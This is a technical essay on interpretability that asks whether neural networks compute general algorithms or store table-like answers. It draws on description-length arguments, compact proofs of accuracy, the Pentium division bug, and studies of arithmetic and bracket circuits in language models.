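"General" can still have a meaning on a finite task if the researcher keeps some pairs out of training, as DeMoss and colleagues did with 80% of the equations for addition modulo 113. A table copied from the training examples has no entries for those pairs, and guesses would be right about once in 113 tries. Using the fact that a + b equals b + a would help a little, but a held-out pair has its mirror image in training only about 20% of the time. Accuracy near 100% on held-out pairs therefore shows that the network computes the missing answers from something the pairs have in common.

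The Clock explanation doesn't show that the network can handle numbers outside the range 0 to 58. The Clock works mathematically for any modulus, but these networks store one point for each number in that range and none for 59. Those 59 points are also a small lookup table, and each sum uses two of its entries.

### When the shortest program contains a table

In the examples so far, a table and an algorithm have shared a short description. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) proves that the search for the shortest consistent program can select a table over a better alternative.

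Suppose a short rule gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every input, but each label in the data is flipped with probability e, independently of the input. A learner receives m distinct labelled inputs and returns the shortest program that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. If m is 10,000 and e is 10%, the program must differ from the rule on about 1,000 inputs.

The obvious program consists of the rule and a list of the exceptions. If each input is 64 bits long, a list of 1,000 exceptions takes 64,000 bits, and even the most compact code for a set of that size takes about 55,000. The two-part code can identify exceptions in fewer bits because sender and receiver share the list of covered inputs, so it can refer to each exception by its place on that list. A standalone program receives only the input, so it must recognise each exception by its content.

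Manoj and Srebro avoid storing the exceptions. Imagine an enormous grid with a column for every possible input and a numbered row for every possible "seed". Each cell contains a 1 with probability k/m, where k is the number of exceptions, and otherwise a 0. The program keeps the number of one row. For each input it looks up the cell in that row, and it reverses the rule's answer if the cell contains a 1. The row therefore has to have a 1 at all k exceptions and a 0 at the other m − k training inputs. The chance that a given row does so is

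(k/m)^k × (1 − k/m)^(m−k) = 2^(−m H(k/m))

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) is the entropy of an event with probability q, the average number of bits needed to record whether it happened. A grid with somewhat more than 2^(m H(k/m)) rows will probably contain a suitable one, and its number takes somewhat more than m H(k/m) bits to write down. H(0.1) is 0.469, so for 10,000 inputs this comes to about 4,690 bits, less than a tenth of the cost of the list.

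The proof still has to find one grid that works for every possible training set, and a short way to describe it. If inputs are b bits long, a seed of m H(k/m) + log₂ m + log₂ b + 1 bits gives 2mb times as many rows as the reciprocal of the chance above. The probability that every row fails on a particular training set is then below e^(−2mb) (here e is the base of natural logarithms). There are fewer than 2^(m+mb) training sets to consider, so by the union bound the probability that a random grid fails on any of them is below one. At least one grid must therefore work for all of them. Nobody needs to write that grid out, because the program can go through all possible grids in a fixed order and use the first that works. This instruction has a fixed length. Including the numbers m and k, the whole program takes

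length of the rule + m H(k/m) + 3 log₂ m + log₂ b + a constant

In the example, the two logarithmic terms add up to about 46 bits.

On new inputs, the chosen row has nothing to do with which labels are wrong. It reverses the rule's answer with probability e wherever it is consulted. The program's output differs from the label if the label was flipped and the program didn't reverse the rule, or if the program reversed the rule and the label was not flipped. The probability of this is

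e(1−e) + (1−e)e = 2e(1−e)

With 10% noise, the short program disagrees with 18% of new labels. New inputs are almost never among the exceptions listed in the longer program, so it follows the rule and disagrees with about 10%. Measured against the correct rule instead of the noisy labels, the short program is wrong on about 10% of new inputs and the longer one on almost none.

Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest program that reproduces the labels behaves no better than this construction. Any such program must contain about m H(e) bits of information about the noise, because nothing else predicts which labels are flipped. The shortest program is barely longer than that plus the rule, so it has almost no room to record which inputs were in the training data. If it departed from the rule at different rates on training and new inputs, its outputs would reveal something about which inputs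 were in the training data, and storing that information would take more bits. The rate on training inputs is e, so the rate on new inputs must be almost the same. As m grows, the error on new labels converges to 2e(1−e). The argument doesn't apply to the list of exceptions, because the list uses tens of thousands of bits to record which inputs were in the training data.

The Occam bound still holds here, but a program of 0.469 bits per input is so long that the bound shows only that its error is at most about 33%.

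The theorem concerns yes-or-no labels and inputs that don't repeat, and searching through all possible grids would take time doubly exponential in the number of training inputs. Manoj and Srebro point out that, for this reason, their proof doesn't carry over to the smallest neural network that fits the data. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) closed much of this gap. It studies networks at least 16 layers deep whose connections are either present or absent and whose units output 0 or 1. It shows how to combine units that compute the rule with units that reproduce the label flips, using about m H(e) connections for the flips. With enough data, the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels again has an error of 2e(1−e), and so does a typical network picked at random from those that fit. Neither result covers networks produced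 by ordinary training.

When we explain a network, its departures from a rule act as noise. Suppose a network with yes-or-no outputs follows a rule on 90% of inputs and departs from it in an apparently random way on the rest. The shortest program that reproduces all the recorded outputs would mispredict about 18% of new ones, while the rule alone, which gets 10% of the recorded outputs wrong, would mispredict about 10%.

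It is therefore safer to keep the corrections separate, as a two-part code does, and to use only the rule for prediction. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) shows that if the noise is independent of the input, choosing the rule with the smallest combined length of rule and corrections eventually leads to the good rule as the data grows, although no single amount of data is enough for every case.

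If the rule's mistakes are not independent noise, the method can fail however much data there is. In the worst case that Zhu and Srebro construct, one good rule is wrong 10% of the time, and there is an infinite numbered list of bad rules, each wrong, say, 27% of the time. A bad rule matches all m labels with probability 0.73^m, so one of the first (1/0.73)^m or so probably does. Writing down that rule's number takes about 0.454m bits, and the rule needs no corrections. Correcting the good rule takes 0.469m bits, so the two-part code selects the bad rule. The same thing can happen when the bad rules have any error rate up to 27.8%. Giving the rule's length more weight as data accumulate, for example by multiplying it by the square root of m, fixes the problem. A test on fresh inputs would also expose the bad rule.

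### Table entries that serve many contexts

Language models contain a more useful kind of table. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its internal activity into features, which are components that become active when the input or the coming output has some recognisable property. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, around 92. Another group determines the last digit. It includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature promotes answers that end in 5. Together the two groups produce 95.

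The last-digit feature works like an entry in a one-digit addition table. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. The match may be partly a coincidence, because when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, but 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

Such entries are needed because of how a feature of this kind works. It adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a single feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 combine the same four contributions in different pairs, so the feature would also have to be active for at least one of them. No feature can therefore compute "the sum is 5" directly from the separate numbers, and the model uses the table entries as an intermediate step. Finding table-like parts in a network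 is thus weak evidence that the network has memorised its answers.

The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of astronomical observations, it was active where the text gave the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, which is minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The table is indexed by a property that many texts share, so it can give an answer for a text that nobody has listed.

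Such reuse can also mislead someone who has a short explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, can answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. Its internal representations of the months form a circle, which suggests a clock with twelve positions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that the model instead adds 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features that compute the sum repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. According to *a geometric calculator*, an account of the same work by the interpretability company Goodfire, the model seems to use one "addition module" for several tasks. The expression (a+b)%12 would therefore predict the right months without describing how the model computes them.

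These studies have not found a step that moves from column to column with a carry. Claude uses its entry for 6 and 9 in many contexts, but that is not evidence about sums of twelve-digit numbers. How far arithmetic built from many such partial rules can extend is a separate question.

### Checks on a particular network

A researcher with a short explanation can first check whether the network repeats a step while answering. In a conventional machine, timing reveals a repeated step. The 1620 needed 80 microseconds more for every extra digit, whereas looking up a sum in a full table takes the same time for small and large numbers. Timing doesn't help with a network that answers in a single pass, because it does the same amount of work on every input of the same length. The researcher has to look inside the network instead, for instance by disabling the part that adds the units column and checking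 whether the tens column goes wrong too. If the network has a separate copy of the step for each column, it can handle only as many columns as it has copies.

A second check is to give the network an input that the supposed table can't contain. For ordinary addition, this could be a number one digit longer than any in training. For modular addition, it has to be a pair that the researcher held out of training, so the check is impossible if the network was trained on every pair. An answer alone is not evidence of a general algorithm, because a neural network, unlike a stored list, outputs something for every input. Manoj and Srebro's program with its grid does too. The researcher has to compare the output with what the explanation predicts, on enough inputs to make lucky matches unlikely.

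The researcher can also damage one component and count how many answers change. In the full table for 8-bit addition, one wrong entry changes one of the 65,536 sums. In the eight-entry table, if the entry for 1 + 1 with no incoming carry wrongly outputs a carry of 0, the adder never carries and gets 58,975 of the 65,536 sums wrong. In a Clock network for addition modulo 59, moving the point for the number 7 can affect the 117 pairs that contain a 7. Which answers change matters as much as how many. If Llama used a separate table for months, damage to that table would leave its ordinary sums intact, whereas damage to a shared addition module should disrupt both month calculations and ordinary sums.

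## Checking whether a long explanation hides a general algorithm

A network may run a general algorithm rather than merely store its answers, even if every accurate description of it is long. Some general algorithms need long descriptions because they contain special cases or many fixed numbers. Training also leaves small irregularities in a network's parameters, which can make an exact description long even when the underlying procedure is simple.

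### Special cases

In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is also divisible by 100, in which case it must be divisible by 400 as well. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not. The rule has an exception, and an exception to that exception, yet it gives the right answer for every year. In Python it can take this form:

`y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`

The full leap-year rule takes 33 characters, or 264 bits. Someone looking for the shortest description would need a great deal of data before choosing it. Suppose the covered inputs are the 199 years from 1901 to 2099. The heuristic `y%4==0` takes 48 bits and is right for all of them, because the only century year in that period is 2000, which was a leap year. Even a table with one bit per year takes only 199 bits.

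Over longer periods, the heuristic is wrong on three years in every 400, but a two-part code can correct each mistake by recording its position. A period of 2,400 years contains 18 mistakes, and each position takes 12 bits, so the heuristic and its corrections take 48 + 216 = 264 bits. The full rule also takes 264 bits, so it is the shorter description only for periods longer than 2,400 years.

A correction for 1900 applies only to that year, while the clause about divisibility by 100 also applies to 2100, 2200 and every later century year.

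### Large constants

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers with a general procedure that relied on a stored table. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the method, a form of long division in base 4. At each step the chip chooses a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracts q times the divisor d from the current remainder p, and multiplies the result by 4:

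p(next) = 4(p − qd)

Because digits can be negative, the chip can choose a digit that is slightly too large and correct for it at the next step. Each choice only has to keep the size of the remainder to at most 8/3 times the divisor. Edelman proves that if every step does this, the digits converge to the exact quotient.

The chip looks up each digit of the quotient in the table, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) describes reading the table's contents off the chip with a microscope, and reports 2,048 entries of two bits each, or 4,096 bits in all. The Pentium works internally with 64 significant bits, of which the first is always 1, so the same 2,048 entries serve all 2^126 possible pairs of digit strings to divide.

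On the first chips, five table entries contained 0 instead of 2. A division that reaches one of them leaves a remainder about ten times the divisor, and no later digit can bring it back into range. Intel blamed a script that had left out the five entries. The microscope study found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traced them to a wrong boundary in the formula that defined the table.

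Five of the 2,048 entries are bad, or about 1 in 410, but only about 1 in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong. *Core Technologies* (1995), an article in the magazine BYTE, gives the same rate and places the usual error around the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Edelman shows that errors are this rare because a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor has six consecutive ones in its fifth to tenth binary places. A tester using random divisions would need about 41 billion of them for a 99% chance of seeing an error.

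Someone who knows the procedure can do much better by checking the 2,048 entries against the 8/3 limit. No division reaches some of the entries, so the checker also has to know which ones may hold any value. Edelman quotes a warning from Pratt, another analyst of the bug, that people who believe an entry is unreachable will not write a test for it.

Strictly speaking, the early Pentium did not run a general algorithm, because it got some valid divisions wrong. Its procedure was general, though, and Intel fixed the chip by changing only the constants. The corrected table has a shorter description than the faulty one. Intel filled all the unused entries with 2, which removed a jagged boundary and reduced the circuit that holds the table from 112 rows to 74. Edelman gives a program of about ten lines that generates the table's entries, so how long a description a set of constants seems to need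 depends partly on whether anyone has found the pattern behind them.

### When a procedure becomes shorter than a table

Suppose that a procedure takes 50,000 bits, including its constants, and that each answer takes 8 bits. A plain table of n answers takes 8n bits, so the two are equally long when

n = 50,000 / 8 = 6,250

For 1,000 inputs, the table takes 8,000 bits, and a researcher who always prefers the shorter description would choose it over the procedure. For 10,000 inputs, the table takes 80,000 bits, and the same researcher would choose the procedure. The network is the same in both cases, and only the number of inputs checked has changed. If each answer is longer, the table becomes longer than the procedure at a smaller number of inputs. For instance, the 4,096 bits of the Pentium's table would hold only 64 quotients of 64 bits each.

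Passing the crossing point does not guarantee anything useful by itself. If the researcher finds the 50,000-bit procedure and checks it on the same inputs, the Occam bound on its error rate at 99% confidence stays above 100% until there are about 34,700 inputs. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 3.5 million inputs. The procedure's length no longer affects the bound if the researcher settles on the procedure before testing it on fresh inputs. A long explanation therefore needs a fresh test more than a short one does, but it can pass that test just as well.

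### Noise in the parameters

An explanation of a trained network can be long for a reason that does not apply to hand-written programs. Gross and colleagues studied this in small networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

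The attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up in size, so the largest number dominates, and the network then copies the number it attends to. Writing `max(x)` as a prediction of the output takes 48 bits, but an exact account of the behaviour must also correct the network's wrong answers. A network of average accuracy gives about 13,400 of these, and each correction takes 24 bits to identify the input and 6 to state the output. The corrections total about 400,000 bits, more than the roughly 266,000 needed to write out every parameter at 32 bits each.

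Gross and colleagues turned the explanation into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. They measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic needed to check it. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst possible value, because it cannot take for granted that the omitted part is harmless. Of their 102 strategies, these five show the pattern:

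| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Group inputs by three of their numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group inputs by two of their numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group by two, and reduce attention to its main component | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with the cheapest treatment of the remainder | 2 million | 31.6% |

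The three-number proof uses a mathematical property of these one-layer networks. We can use the numbers in any input to form simpler inputs that each contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original input too. The proof also computes shared intermediate results once instead of repeating them, so it takes about four million times less computation than running every input.

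The same strategy works for networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers. Running every input would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, even though almost none of the inputs it covers have ever been run.

The shorter proofs are weaker because small errors accumulate. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. The largest component of that product represents the size of a number and is about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component loses little. But multiplying out the matrices is one of the computation-heavy steps that a short proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors from each approximation reinforced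 one another in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which was too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

For example, if 1,000 terms each have size 0.01 and random signs, their sum is usually about 0.3 above or below zero. Someone who knows only the sizes can't rule out a sum as large as 10. Listing every sign would give the exact sum, but the list is long. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They call these errors structureless.

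So a weak bound is poor evidence that a network lacks a general procedure. These networks are right on 99.92% of inputs, whichever proof is used. A change to the proof alone raised the two-number bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation, because the new proof less often combined worst cases that cannot occur together. The bounds still give some information about the explanation, since among proofs of the same length they were tighter for networks whose attention came closer to having a single component, as the explanation assumes.

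### What later work has made of the noise

Apparent noise is sometimes part of the network's procedure. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a Pizza network for addition modulo 59. The Pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for 98%. The difference came from a weak second signal in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. The Pizza mechanism is weakest when the two input points are nearly opposite each other on the circle, and the second signal lets the network handle those pairs by supporting the correct answer.

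In the same study, Yip and colleagues extended compact proofs to a layer of nonlinear neurons, which the largest-number networks do not have. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Using this explanation, they proved without running every input that the layer's relative error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error is 3% to 5%. Gaps and overlaps between the rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers know of no quick way to calculate by how much.

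A weak bound can also show that an explanation is wrong about a particular network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five items. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as a check of every pair. The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but for about half, the guaranteed accuracy was close to 0%. The researchers inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required combinations of neurons.

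Wu and colleagues nevertheless caution that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may give a looser bound than necessary. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network described individual neurons correctly but gave no useful bound for any of the 100 networks.

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. In *40*, a 2025 interview with Filan, Jason Gross described projects that retrain networks to suppress noise that serves no function. Interference from parts of the network that do useful work elsewhere is harder to remove, but Gross had not met any fundamental obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes getting informative bounds for much larger networks as an open problem. ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term, and its surprise accounting credits explanations that fall short of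 proof.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) retrained the explanation instead of the network. Their explanation was a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a language model's internal values as a short list of active features. For one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, training the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified limit on its error by about 90%, across inputs that include synonym substitutions. It also cut the number of active features by 81%, to about 14. So an explanation can be made simpler and given a tighter guarantee at the same time, at least for a single layer. The verification tools cannot yet handle the whole model, and the guarantee covers how closely the autoencoder matches the layer, not whether the model runs a general algorithm.

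### Procedure, constants and exceptions

A researcher can assess a long description by separately counting the bits that state the procedure, the constants it uses, and the exceptions listed one by one, instead of judging the description by its total length.

The procedure an explanation describes determines which inputs the explanation could cover. A proof can sometimes establish which inputs these are, as Edelman's does for division. The procedure's length is a poor guide to how many inputs it handles correctly, since `y%4==0` is shorter than the full leap-year rule but gives the right answer for fewer years.

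It is useful to ask how many inputs share each constant. The Pentium's table has 2,048 entries no matter how many divisions someone checks, whereas a table of answers needs a new entry for each new input, as the 8-bit adder did when its numbers grew to 9 bits. Gross and colleagues count a related quantity, the free values that a proof must still read from the network after assuming the explanation's structure. For the four-number task, a proof that runs every input has about 2^30 of these values, and one that groups inputs by three numbers has about 2^14.

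An exception listed on its own describes only one input. The share of exceptions in a random sample helps to estimate how often the explanation fails on inputs from the same source, but the list doesn't show where it will fail elsewhere. Some exceptions may have a common cause, and a single special case can then replace them. For example, the copying step in the largest-number networks is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences made up entirely of such numbers, and a single clause could flag them all.

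The bits that noise adds to an explanation can be counted under exceptions or constants, so noise doesn't need its own category. If the explanation only has to predict the network's answers, noise adds bits only when it changes an answer, which then has to be listed as an exception. If the explanation also has to reproduce the network's intermediate values exactly, noise adds bits to the constants.

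### When exceptions count against generality

Exceptions are evidence against a general algorithm when new ones keep appearing as the researcher tries new kinds of input. The leap-year heuristic `y%4==0` needs no corrections from 1901 to 2099, but it needs them for 2100, 2200, 2300 and an endless series of later years, while the full rule never needs any.

Drawing more inputs from the same source can't replace testing new kinds of input. If an explanation fails on 0.1% of inputs from a source, 10,000 inputs will produce about 10 exceptions and 100,000 will produce about 100, even if a single fault causes them all. The researcher should keep the explanation fixed, including its special cases, test it on longer inputs or different ranges, and record how much each new kind of input adds to the description. If every range needs new corrections, the explanation is a patchwork of rules, however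 well it fits the ranges already covered.

The number of failures matters less than whether the description already accounts for them. After the Pentium's fault became public, Andreas Kaiser found 23 numbers whose reciprocals the chip got wrong. The engineer Tim Coe worked out the division method from such failures, built a simulation that matched the chip, and identified the five table entries that had to be faulty. Once the description included those entries, it didn't need to get longer to cover further failing divisions of the same kind.

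## Checking whether a few broad rules fit only the tested inputs

A network can behave as a short explanation describes on every input, tested or new, and still get the new ones wrong. The explanation then describes heuristics that happen to work on the tested inputs, and the researcher has to find out where they stop working.

Leonhard Euler's formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Suppose a machine is meant to output a prime for any whole number n, and someone has checked it on those 40 inputs. The expression `n*n+n+41` is a short explanation of the machine's outputs. It takes 64 bits, while a table of the 40 outputs takes 440. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41² and therefore not prime. If the machine computes the formula, it fails at its task on this input, even though the explanation predicts its output correctly.

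This must happen because the formula equals n(n + 1) + 41. At n = 40, that is 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41. When n is a multiple of 41, both n(n + 1) and 41 are divisible by 41, so their sum is too. A casual test can easily miss the failure because 46 of the 60 outputs from n = 40 to n = 99 are still prime.

The formula n² + n + 17 is the same length, but it gives primes only up to n = 15, and at n = 16 it gives 17². A reader can work out where each formula fails from the formula itself, but not from its length.

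### A circuit that averages brackets

The bracket-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found at OpenAI fails in the same way. If open brackets make up a large enough share of the text so far, the circuit closes a Python list with two brackets, as a nested list requires. Otherwise, it uses one. The researchers trained the model with nearly all of its parameters fixed at zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in their sparsest models), so that each part connects to only a few others. For each task, they then looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value.

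For brackets, this left 4 edges and 7 nodes, each carrying a single number. An open bracket activates three channels, which the circuit adds into one value. An attention head averages that value with equal weight over all tokens (words, word fragments or symbols) so far, and a head two layers later compares the average with a fixed threshold.

A simplified count shows why this fails on long lists. Let an open bracket count as 1 and every other token as 0. Suppose the text starts with `x =` and each number, comma and bracket is one token. A flat list of n numbers then has one open bracket among 2n + 2 tokens, while a nested list with n numbers in its first row has two open brackets among 2n + 3 tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.1.

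| Numbers in the list | Average for a flat list | Average for a nested list | Closing brackets for the nested list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.154 | two (right) |
| 8 | 0.056 | 0.105 | two (right) |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.095 | one (wrong) |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.047 | one (wrong) |
| 70 | 0.007 | 0.014 | one (wrong) |

The number of open brackets stays at two while the number of tokens grows, so the average falls towards zero. A nested list of 20 numbers has a lower average than a flat list of 5. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would let the model classify the nested list of 20 correctly, but it would then treat flat lists of up to 11 numbers as nested. In this simplified version, a single threshold can separate the two kinds only if the longest nested list has at most twice as many numbers as the shortest flat one. If all the covered lists are of similar length, the rule can classify all of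 them correctly.

When Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on nested lists of up to about 70 elements, its errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal.

They also predicted from the circuit that a stray open bracket would make the model treat a flat list as nested. To test this, they put the comment "Don't get distracted: [" on the line before a flat list of five numbers, and the model closed the list with two brackets. In the simplified count, a seven-token comment with one open bracket raises the average for that list from 1/12 to 2/19 (about 0.105), just above the threshold.

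The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported these failures only for the sparse model. A later version adds that long lists also cause failures in dense models of similar capability, whose parameters are mostly nonzero. The failure is therefore not specific to sparse training. The dense models may also be averaging brackets, but they could fail in the same way through a different mechanism.

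### Finding the limit in the explanation

The circuit's size does not reveal its problem with long lists, because a rule that subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets would be about as short and would work for lists of any length. That rule would still fail on the stray bracket unless it also skipped comments.

Comparing circuits by size doesn't help either. In another model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that predicts whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, more than the bracket circuit. It finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type, rather than averaging over all the text with equal weight. Attention to a single token can also weaken as a text gets longer, so this circuit may have limits too, but finding them would require examining its steps.

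The averaging step shows that the bracket circuit is not a general algorithm. An average depends on the number of open brackets, which matters for the task, but also on the length of the text, which should not. A researcher can check any explanation this way by asking which properties of the input affect the result of each step. If one of these properties is irrelevant to the correct answer and hardly varies among the covered inputs, the researcher should construct inputs in which it varies a lot.

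### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models can also combine a large number of narrower heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each model had to give its answer as a single token, with no written working. For the smaller Llama model, the single-token requirement limited the numbers and answers to between 0 and 1,000.

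The researchers looked for important components by replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components with large effects formed a circuit. The circuit retained 96% of the smaller Llama model's performance, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, when the researchers held everything outside it at average values. In the middle and late layers, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough.

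They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched a pattern people could recognise. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond when, for example, one of the numbers is even or falls within a certain range.

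No such rule gives the answer by itself, but several together can. Each rule raises the score of every answer that fits it, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one rule covers results from 150 to 180, another covers results that end in 8, and a third covers results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158, the correct answer, also fits the third.

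Two experiments tested whether the neurons produce the answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on the prompts where that rule applied started at 95% and fell by an average of 29%, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In the second, they selected neurons according to the rules that applied to a particular prompt. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer in Pythia brought accuracy close to zero, a far larger effect than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons.

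This is good evidence about how the models get sums right, but it explains less about how they get sums wrong. The researchers calculated the 96% figure only from prompts that the model had answered correctly. To study the errors, they compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from the smaller Llama model. They suspected that too few rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but on average more rules applied to those sums than to the ones it got right. Together, though, the rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer when the model got the sum wrong. This average difference is too small to predict which sums will fail, whereas Gao and colleagues could predict which lists would fail.

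The content of the rules shows that they have limits. A neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180 does not help when the answer is 15,800, and Nikankin and colleagues doubt that any heuristic of this kind extends to all possible results. They note that they defined the types of rule by looking for patterns that make sense to people, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Their experiments did not cover models that write out their working. Such models could in principle carry digits from column to column.

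### Comparing quantities with units

More recent models seem to use a simpler set of heuristics when they compare measurements. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models came from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

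The correct procedure is to convert both quantities to the same unit and compare them. If r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, the answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers contributes about +1.96 and the difference between the units contributes −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger, but only just.

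The models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. This alone doesn't show that they use heuristics, because a model that converted units with slight rounding errors would also make more mistakes on close comparisons. But mistakes caused by rounding should be scattered, whereas mistakes caused by heuristics should favor a predictable answer.

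Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted simple linear formulas to predict how strongly a model would favour one answer over the other. They used 20,000 comparisons for fitting and 5,000 new ones for testing. These are the R² values for metric lengths in the model Qwen3-4B-Base. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Information used by the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
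|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| A broad set of heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

In close comparisons, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller, the exact margin predicts almost nothing about the model's preference, while two yes-or-no facts about the numbers and units still predict most of it. The researchers found the same trend in the other models and unit systems.

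Knowing which number is larger and which unit is larger can't be enough to answer every question. When the larger number goes with the larger unit, that quantity must be larger. When the larger number goes with the smaller unit, the answer depends on how much the numbers and units differ. In both "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. A rule that uses only those facts must choose the same side both times, but 1.2 m is larger in the first question and smaller in the second. Metric units of length differ by a factor of at least 10, so when two lengths in different units are close, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit.

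The models do not follow such a crude rule exactly. Their errors cluster where the difference in numbers and the difference in units nearly cancel out, which suggests that the sizes of the differences matter too. The two-fact formula also doesn't explain all the variation in their preferences.

To test whether the models use these differences, Sasaki and colleagues located the parts of the models' internal activity that correspond to the difference in numbers and the difference in units. They replaced each part with activity from another question and checked whether the answer changed as expected. In every layer they reported for the 4-billion-parameter model, this worked better than the same test with each quantity converted to a common scale. The common-scale version still did better than chance, so the models may represent converted quantities to some extent. The study covers only short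 answers, so it does not show how models compare quantities when they reason at length first.

### Shortcuts that depend on familiar counts

Some tasks have a natural step-by-step solution that a network can bypass. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each one. It can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s using only two states, "odd" and "even", by switching between them at every 1. This works for a sequence of any length but takes one step per symbol, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols it reads.

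In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can exactly reproduce any finite-state automaton with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. So a network that takes fewer steps than the automaton can still be correct on every sequence of that length. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 16 layers to imitate 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences from the same source. There are far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorised them.

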